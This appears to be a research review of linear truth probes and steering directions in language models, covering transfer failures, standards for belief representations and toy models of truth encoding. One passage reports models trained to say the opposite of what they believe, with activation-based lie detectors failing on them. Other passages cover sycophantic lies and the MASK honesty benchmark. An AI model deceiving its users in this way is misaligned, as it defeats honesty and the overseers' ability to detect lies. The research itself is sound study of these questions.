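A simpler explanation, which Ying and colleagues also raise, is the training data. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and several of the specific directions came from factual datasets, while the general direction was also fitted to sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the measure even more than the general one did, so a general direction fitted only to factual, logical and fictional statements might have done better.

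These directions are logistic regression weights, and a general direction computed by difference in means might steer differently. The results also come from only one model, one layer and one test set. Ying and colleagues call the changes modest because steering shifted confidence without reliably changing answers.

Some directions steered more widely than they classified. Domain-specific directions mostly failed as classifiers outside their own domain, but steering with some that were found on narrow sets, such as statements about chemical elements, improved answers to SimpleQA's much broader questions.

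### Removing the general truth direction

Other evidence suggests that a general truth direction does affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) estimated t_G in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct from affirmative and negated statements on six topics. The prompts told the model to answer incorrectly. Projecting t_G out at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers.

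They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a dictionary of 16,384 features. The table shows how many answers changed when they removed either the whole direction or 16 features.

| Removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole direction t_G | 18.1% |
| Features aligned with t_G to which the output is also sensitive | 12.1% |
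| The features most closely aligned with t_G | 6.8% |
| Random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with t_G changed the probe's score about three times as much as the features in the second row, but changed about half as many answers. This is direct evidence that the probe sums several features and the model uses only some of them. Alignment was a poor predictor of a feature's effect on answers, partly because it doesn't account for how active the feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's actual scores, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction.

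Still, removing the features seems to push answers toward "False" rather than swap true and false. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features in the second row changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Removing a feature takes away both its average contribution and the part that distinguishes true from false, and losing the average can push every answer the same way. The share of answers that changed also varied by topic, from none on statements about animals to 24% on Spanish vocabulary.

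More than one direction can steer a model reliably. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that switched a model's "Yes" and "No" answers to factual statements without changing its responses to unrelated instructions. Removing a single direction switched at least 98.6% of correct answers in each of the five models they tested. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found five orthogonal directions and tried removing random positive mixtures of them. Every mixture they tried switched every answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the switching rate fell to 27.1% with five directions.

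*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns about this kind of inference because a successful intervention shows that a mechanism exists, not that it is unique. Yu and colleagues' directions may not represent truth, because they were trained to switch the model's answer between two words, and a direction for answering "Yes" would do that too. Asking the model to say "No" to true statements would distinguish a truth direction from a "Yes" direction.

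### Variation between inputs and prompts

Steering can work on average and still fail on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions and personality. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. For each input, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer showing the behaviour, fitted a line to this difference against the multiplier, and called the line's slope steerability.

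Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope, so the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on those inputs. The average slope can hide this. For example, if half of the inputs have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 1.

Some of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", and the favoured label differed between datasets. Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when computing the vectors, but balancing can't remove this dependence, because the model's response to the same direction, β_c, still depends on the label.

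Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and reused the original vectors. The effects were weaker on average, but datasets that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though this relation was weak. This could be a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

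Unreliable steering can be partly predicted from the training pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better when the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions and when the two classes are well separated. In the additive model, the first condition holds when the shared effect is large compared with the variation between pairs.

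### How much of a steering direction contexts share

Shafran and Geva measured the variation in β_c more directly. They represented each concept by a set of words that express it and calculated which small change to a given activation would most effectively promote those words. They repeated this in different neutral contexts. The best directions for the same concept were nearly orthogonal across contexts in early layers. They became more similar in later layers, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most models.

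Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for a concept in one context did much worse in another. Its alignment with the concept's words was less than 10% of that of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones. Adding a vector that was poorly aligned with the context could suppress the concept, which may be why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on some of Tan and colleagues' inputs.

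Even with these low cosines, a shared direction can steer in every context, though much more weakly than directions fitted to each one. Suppose the best directions for many contexts are unit vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.2. Their average then has a cosine of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them. If the effect of a step is proportional to this cosine, the average gives 45% of the best possible effect in every context. With pairwise cosines of 0.05, it gives 22%.

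Context also limits what steering along any direction can do. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the model's most likely 2.5%. A truth direction may therefore have little effect when the model gives the correct answer almost no probability. Ying and colleagues found little effect on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer.

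Fixed vectors improve truthfulness on datasets they were not fitted to. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) took vectors from TruthfulQA and tested them in LLaMA-2-7B-chat on two other question sets. Inference-Time Intervention, an earlier method that adds truth directions to selected attention heads, raised the multiple-choice score from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. The paper's new method did better on both. All three datasets used multiple-choice questions, so the results show transfer between question sources more than between formats.

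*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a broader test on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B answered honestly in 53.6% of cases. Three ways of steering with honesty vectors raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were largest on facts already stored in the model or supplied in the prompt, and smaller on less familiar scenarios such as questions about statistics.

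## Whether failed transfer counts against a single belief representation

Failures of transfer may reveal something about the model as well as about the probes. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model had a single representation of truth, a probe that found it would separate true from false in every context.
2. Probes that work in one context often fail in another.
3. Therefore, either the probes have not found such a representation or the model doesn't have one.

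A probe's failure to transfer suggests that it has not found a general representation of truth. Concluding that the model has no such representation also requires evidence that the probe would have found one if it existed.

Levinstein and Herrmann infer from the probes' failures on negated statements that the probes had probably learned something other than truth, but they treat the existence of beliefs in language models as an open empirical question. They reject the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token, since keeping track of what is true could be a good way to predict text.

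How strongly a failed transfer counts against a single representation depends on how the researcher trained the probe. Suppose a single representation is as likely to exist as not. A probe trained only on affirmative statements might fail on negated ones with probability 0.6 if the representation exists and 0.9 if it doesn't. A failure then lowers the probability that it exists only from 0.5 to 0.4. For a probe trained on many opposed contexts, the two failure probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.9, and a failure would lower the probability that the representation exists from 0.5 to 0.1.

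The first premise is also too strong. In the earlier two-number example, a probe that pointed exactly along the effect of truth performed at chance in a new context, because a confound cancelled that effect.

### Four explanations of a failure

A failed transfer has at least four possible explanations, and different observations would support each.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
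|---|---|
| The probe learned a mixture of general and context-specific components. | After training on opposed contexts, the probe works in a context that the training data left out. |
| The model has no settled view of the test items. | The model gives inconsistent answers to rewordings of an item, and even a probe trained in the new context does badly. |
| The probe tracks a neighbouring property, such as "commonly believed". | Where the property and truth differ, the scores follow the property. |
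| The model has several representations of truth. | The model knows the items and each context's own probe works, but a direction fitted to many contexts fails in new ones. Interventions along each context's direction change answers only in that context. |

The explanations can overlap. For example, a mixture can include a neighbouring property that matches truth in one context but not in another.

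For negation, the evidence favours the mixture explanation. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements classify both kinds correctly on new topics, which would be surprising if the model had no truth signal common to both. The other explanations matter more for transfer failures that varied training data has not fixed.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labelled data can never fully separate truth from closely related properties. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth people can settle, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true sentences that remain tend to be easy to verify online, widely believed and socially acceptable to say. A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and still score well. Adding counterexamples such as negated statements rules out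 some of these properties, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can rule out all of them and still label every sentence reliably.

This argument shows only that a probe could have learned something else. For that to happen, the model would have to represent the other property in a form the probe can read. Researchers can test for many of these properties. For instance, they can label common misconceptions as false and check whether the probe tracks truth or common belief. The argument is hardest to answer for questions that experts dispute, because no one can supply the labels needed to check the probe.

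Levinstein and Herrmann extend the argument to methods such as CCS that use consistency instead of labels. For any statement x and any property P, they point out that

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as "true". However, this equation doesn't describe what CCS compares. CCS applies the same probe to a statement and to its negation. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would give both a probability near 0, and CCS would penalise it because the two should add up to 1. To satisfy the objective, the probe would have to detect one property in affirmative statements and a different one in negated statements. The broader point still holds, because Farquhar and colleagues proved that the objective accepts any yes–no feature of the questions.

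Another candidate on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, "believed by person X", may explain why many probes failed in the role-play tests of von Klinski and colleagues.

### When the model has no settled view

Bao and colleagues attribute failures on negated statements to the language model. They reason that if a simple classifier can separate two kinds of input, the model must represent them differently. They therefore take the better transfer in more capable models as a sign that those models represent truth more consistently.

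They also measured how well each layer separated true from false statements, dividing the variance between the two classes by the variance within them. In Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, this ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish vocabulary. On the other topics, the model barely separated the classes at any layer, which suggests that a probe had little to transfer.

If a model had no truth signal, a probe would perform at chance, so a missing signal can't explain the reversed predictions that Levinstein and Herrmann found on negated statements. Bao and colleagues count both chance-level and reversed predictions as failures, so their totals don't show which problem the weaker models had.

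A confident probe score also doesn't prove that the model represents a statement as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which are neither true nor false. Probes with only two classes often labelled such statements "true" or "false" with high confidence.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested how easily a model's judgements of true statements change. In one test, they asked 21 models whether a statement was true, false or neither, then asked again after showing them 100 statements about invented things. Models often retracted more than half of their earlier "true" judgements. Statements about well-known fiction generally had less effect. The judgements that changed often concerned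 ambiguous, technical or obscure statements.

The size of this effect may partly reflect the prompt, since 100 meaningless statements just before the question could make a model more likely to answer "neither". But Dies and colleagues also retrained linear probes with the invented statements labelled as true, and these statements generally caused more instability in the probes too. Transfer tests that include obscure facts may therefore fail on items about which the model has no stable judgement.

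One way to ensure that a model has a particular belief is to train it to hold that belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney verified their beliefs in their written reasoning and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities worked better in more capable models, but all of them did much worse on the 13 trained models. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, and it had an advantage because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

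If the verification is sound, a lack of settled views can't explain these failures. They could still occur because the probes learned a mixture or because the training changed how the models represent truth.

### Four standards for a belief representation

Deciding whether a model has a single belief representation also requires a definition of one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

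- Accuracy: the scores are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. True beliefs could then help to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the scores roughly obey logic or the rules of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score.
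- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, when producing text. If an edit makes "Umbrellas help keep people dry" look false to the model, it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella on a rainy day.

Use matters because a probe can be accurate without reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier compared this to the case of an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast perfectly by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the reversed predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to the original ones.

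Failure to transfer to negated statements is mainly evidence that a representation does not meet the standard of coherence, while failure to transfer to a new subject is evidence that it does not meet the standard of uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against both coherence and uniformity.

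Herrmann and Levinstein adopt uniformity for practical reasons, because researchers need a way to read beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves. They acknowledge that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require it. A model might track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects. They say such a model would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them. So even a convincing case against a single representation would not show that the model has no beliefs.

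Uniformity also depends on how complicated the reading method is allowed to be. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept a rule that reads simple statements at one layer and conjunctions at a later one, if it worked across subjects. But if the truth direction lies along the same line in every subject and its sign changes between subjects, they count this as different ways of reading.

A more complicated probe may compute a statement's truth value itself rather than read it from the model. In early layers, for example, a model may represent whether a city and a country match, and separately whether the sentence contains "not". A probe that multiplies these two features would classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly, even if the model had not yet combined them. Showing that the model has also computed the truth value requires evidence that the model uses it.

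### Whether scores respond coherently to premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested coherence by putting a premise before a hypothesis. For example, the premise might be that December falls in New York's winter, and the hypothesis that New York's days are shortest in December. The prompt described each as correct or incorrect.

A probe's score for the hypothesis could reflect three kinds of belief:

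- A prior belief ignores the premise, so the score never changes.
- A conditional belief takes the prompt at its word. Calling a supporting premise correct should raise the score, and calling it incorrect should not.
- A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise. The score should be the same whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on school science questions, with each probe at the layer where its errors were lowest overall. The first three numeric columns give the average probability assigned to hypotheses that the premises support. The last two give the change caused by irrelevant text divided by the change caused by the real premises.

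| Probe | Premises called correct | Premises called incorrect | No premises | Random characters | Unrelated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means, trained without premises | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Difference in means, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
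| The model's own choice of "correct" or "incorrect" | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The probes' scores are not prior beliefs, because they clearly changed with the premises even when the probes' training data had none. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe was accurate but insensitive to premises. The logistic regression scores fall between the other two kinds of belief, because premises called incorrect still raised the probability, though by less than premises called correct. The difference-in-means scores came closer to accepting what the prompt said about whether its premises were correct.

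Irrelevant text had a surprisingly large effect. For the logistic regression probe trained without premises, random characters changed the score 0.89 times as much as the real premises did. A uniform shift in the scores is unlikely to explain this, because Schouten and colleagues combined the scores for calling each hypothesis correct and incorrect, which largely cancels such shifts. But they measured the size of each change regardless of direction, so random fluctuations count as errors even if they average out to zero.

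Schouten and colleagues conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to these models. They accept that either the probes or the model could be at fault, and their results contain evidence of both. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters on the logistic regression probe, so the training data was part of the problem. But the model's own answers were at least as sensitive to irrelevant text as any probe in the table, so a better probe might still find incoherent judgements.

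Another dataset shows how a related property can interfere. It describes pictures that the model can't see, but the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label. At its most accurate layer, a logistic regression probe trained without premises gave supported hypotheses a probability of 0.67 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.75 when it called the premise incorrect. Neither a conditional nor a marginal belief would produce this pattern.

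Schouten and colleagues also tested whether Llama-2-13B uses a truth direction in reasoning, by moving the activations of supporting premises towards "false" along it. The probability of the supported hypotheses fell by up to about 10 percentage points, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. Moving one statement along the direction therefore changes where the model places a later, related statement, as expected if the model uses the direction in reasoning. The effect was smaller when the direction was found with logistic regression than with difference in means.

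### How a single truth encoding could arise

Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model shows why a model might develop a truth representation. It separated true from false statements only after memorising facts. They hypothesise that in ordinary text, as in the toy model's training data, true statements tend to appear near other true ones and false statements near other false ones, so recognising one falsehood helps a model predict the next.

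As evidence, they analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked an event "false" if the article said it did not happen. Two events from the same article were both marked "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This shows that denials cluster within articles, but not that false claims do.

Each example in the toy model's training data contains two pairs, each consisting of, say, a country and its capital. Either both pairs are correct or both have randomly chosen answers. If the first pair is wrong, the model should be less confident in the answer it has memorised for the second. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reduces prediction error by 1 bit per example when half the examples are correct, but by only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The truth encoding still emerged when 99% of examples were correct, but it took about 7,500 training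 batches, whereas the model had memorised the pairs within the first 1,000.

The mechanism compares the answer in the text with the one in memory. For the country, the layer subtracts the country's own vector and adds the vector of its memorised capital. For the capital, it subtracts the capital's own vector and adds the vector of the country it belongs to. Here are the sums for a correct and an incorrect pair:

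- France and Paris: −France + Paris − Paris + France = 0
- France and Rome: −France + Paris − Rome + Italy

If these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the second sum has length 2.

Normalisation then turns this difference in length into a linear signal by rescaling every activation to the same length. Suppose, for simplicity, that each activation also contains a constant component of length 1. The correct pair has a total length of 1, so rescaling to length 1 leaves the constant component at 1. The incorrect pair has a length of √5, so rescaling shrinks the constant component to 0.45. A linear probe can now separate the pairs using this component, which was the same for both before normalisation. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their model's activations are linearly separable only after normalisation.

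In this simplified version, any mismatch would shrink the same component, whether the text gave the wrong capital or the wrong language, so one direction could cover many kinds of fact. But Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this. Their toy data contains only one relation between subjects and answers, and they also trained small transformers on ordinary sentences one relation at a time. They leave transfer between relations to future work.

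Their hypothesis suggests that a truth signal shared across topics would improve predictions if errors in one topic tend to accompany errors in another. For example, a text with false claims about the moon landing might also be more likely to contain false claims about the shape of the Earth. If errors cluster only within a topic, separate signals would work just as well.

The toy model also can't distinguish truth from frequency. A "true" answer is the one that usually follows a subject in its training data, so the model may be learning a related property such as "commonly asserted".

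Ravfogel and colleagues found a related effect in Llama-3-8B. When the sentences before a statement about the language someone speaks were false, the correct answer was up to 4.55 times less probable than when they were true. This suggests a real model adjusts to the truthfulness of its context, but this test also covered only one relation.

### Directions of differing generality

Because joint training succeeded, Ying and colleagues reject the inference from failed transfer to separate representations. They also reject the inference from good transfer to a single representation, since two domains that transfer well may still have further directions specific to each. They propose a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", in which truth directions of all degrees of generality coexist in a model. If so, researchers who argue for domain-specific truth directions and those who argue for a general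 one can both be right.

This hypothesis is hard to refute with the tests they used. Even if the model has no shared truth representation, joint training can find a direction that works in every training domain, and quirks of individual datasets can produce domain-specific directions. Applying the direction to a kind of truth or lie left out of its training would be a stronger test.

Ying and colleagues call something a truth direction if it encodes truth, whether or not the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief representation to be both uniform across contexts and used by the model. The steering results described earlier suggest that, of these two requirements, the general direction met only uniformity and most of the specific directions met only use.

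If that pattern held up, it would be better evidence for several representations than any failure of transfer. But the general direction may have steered badly only because its training data included sycophantic lies. A more decisive experiment would be to steer with a single general direction on affirmative and negated statements about subjects it was not fitted to. If the model's answers changed as intended in every case, that direction would meet both standards.
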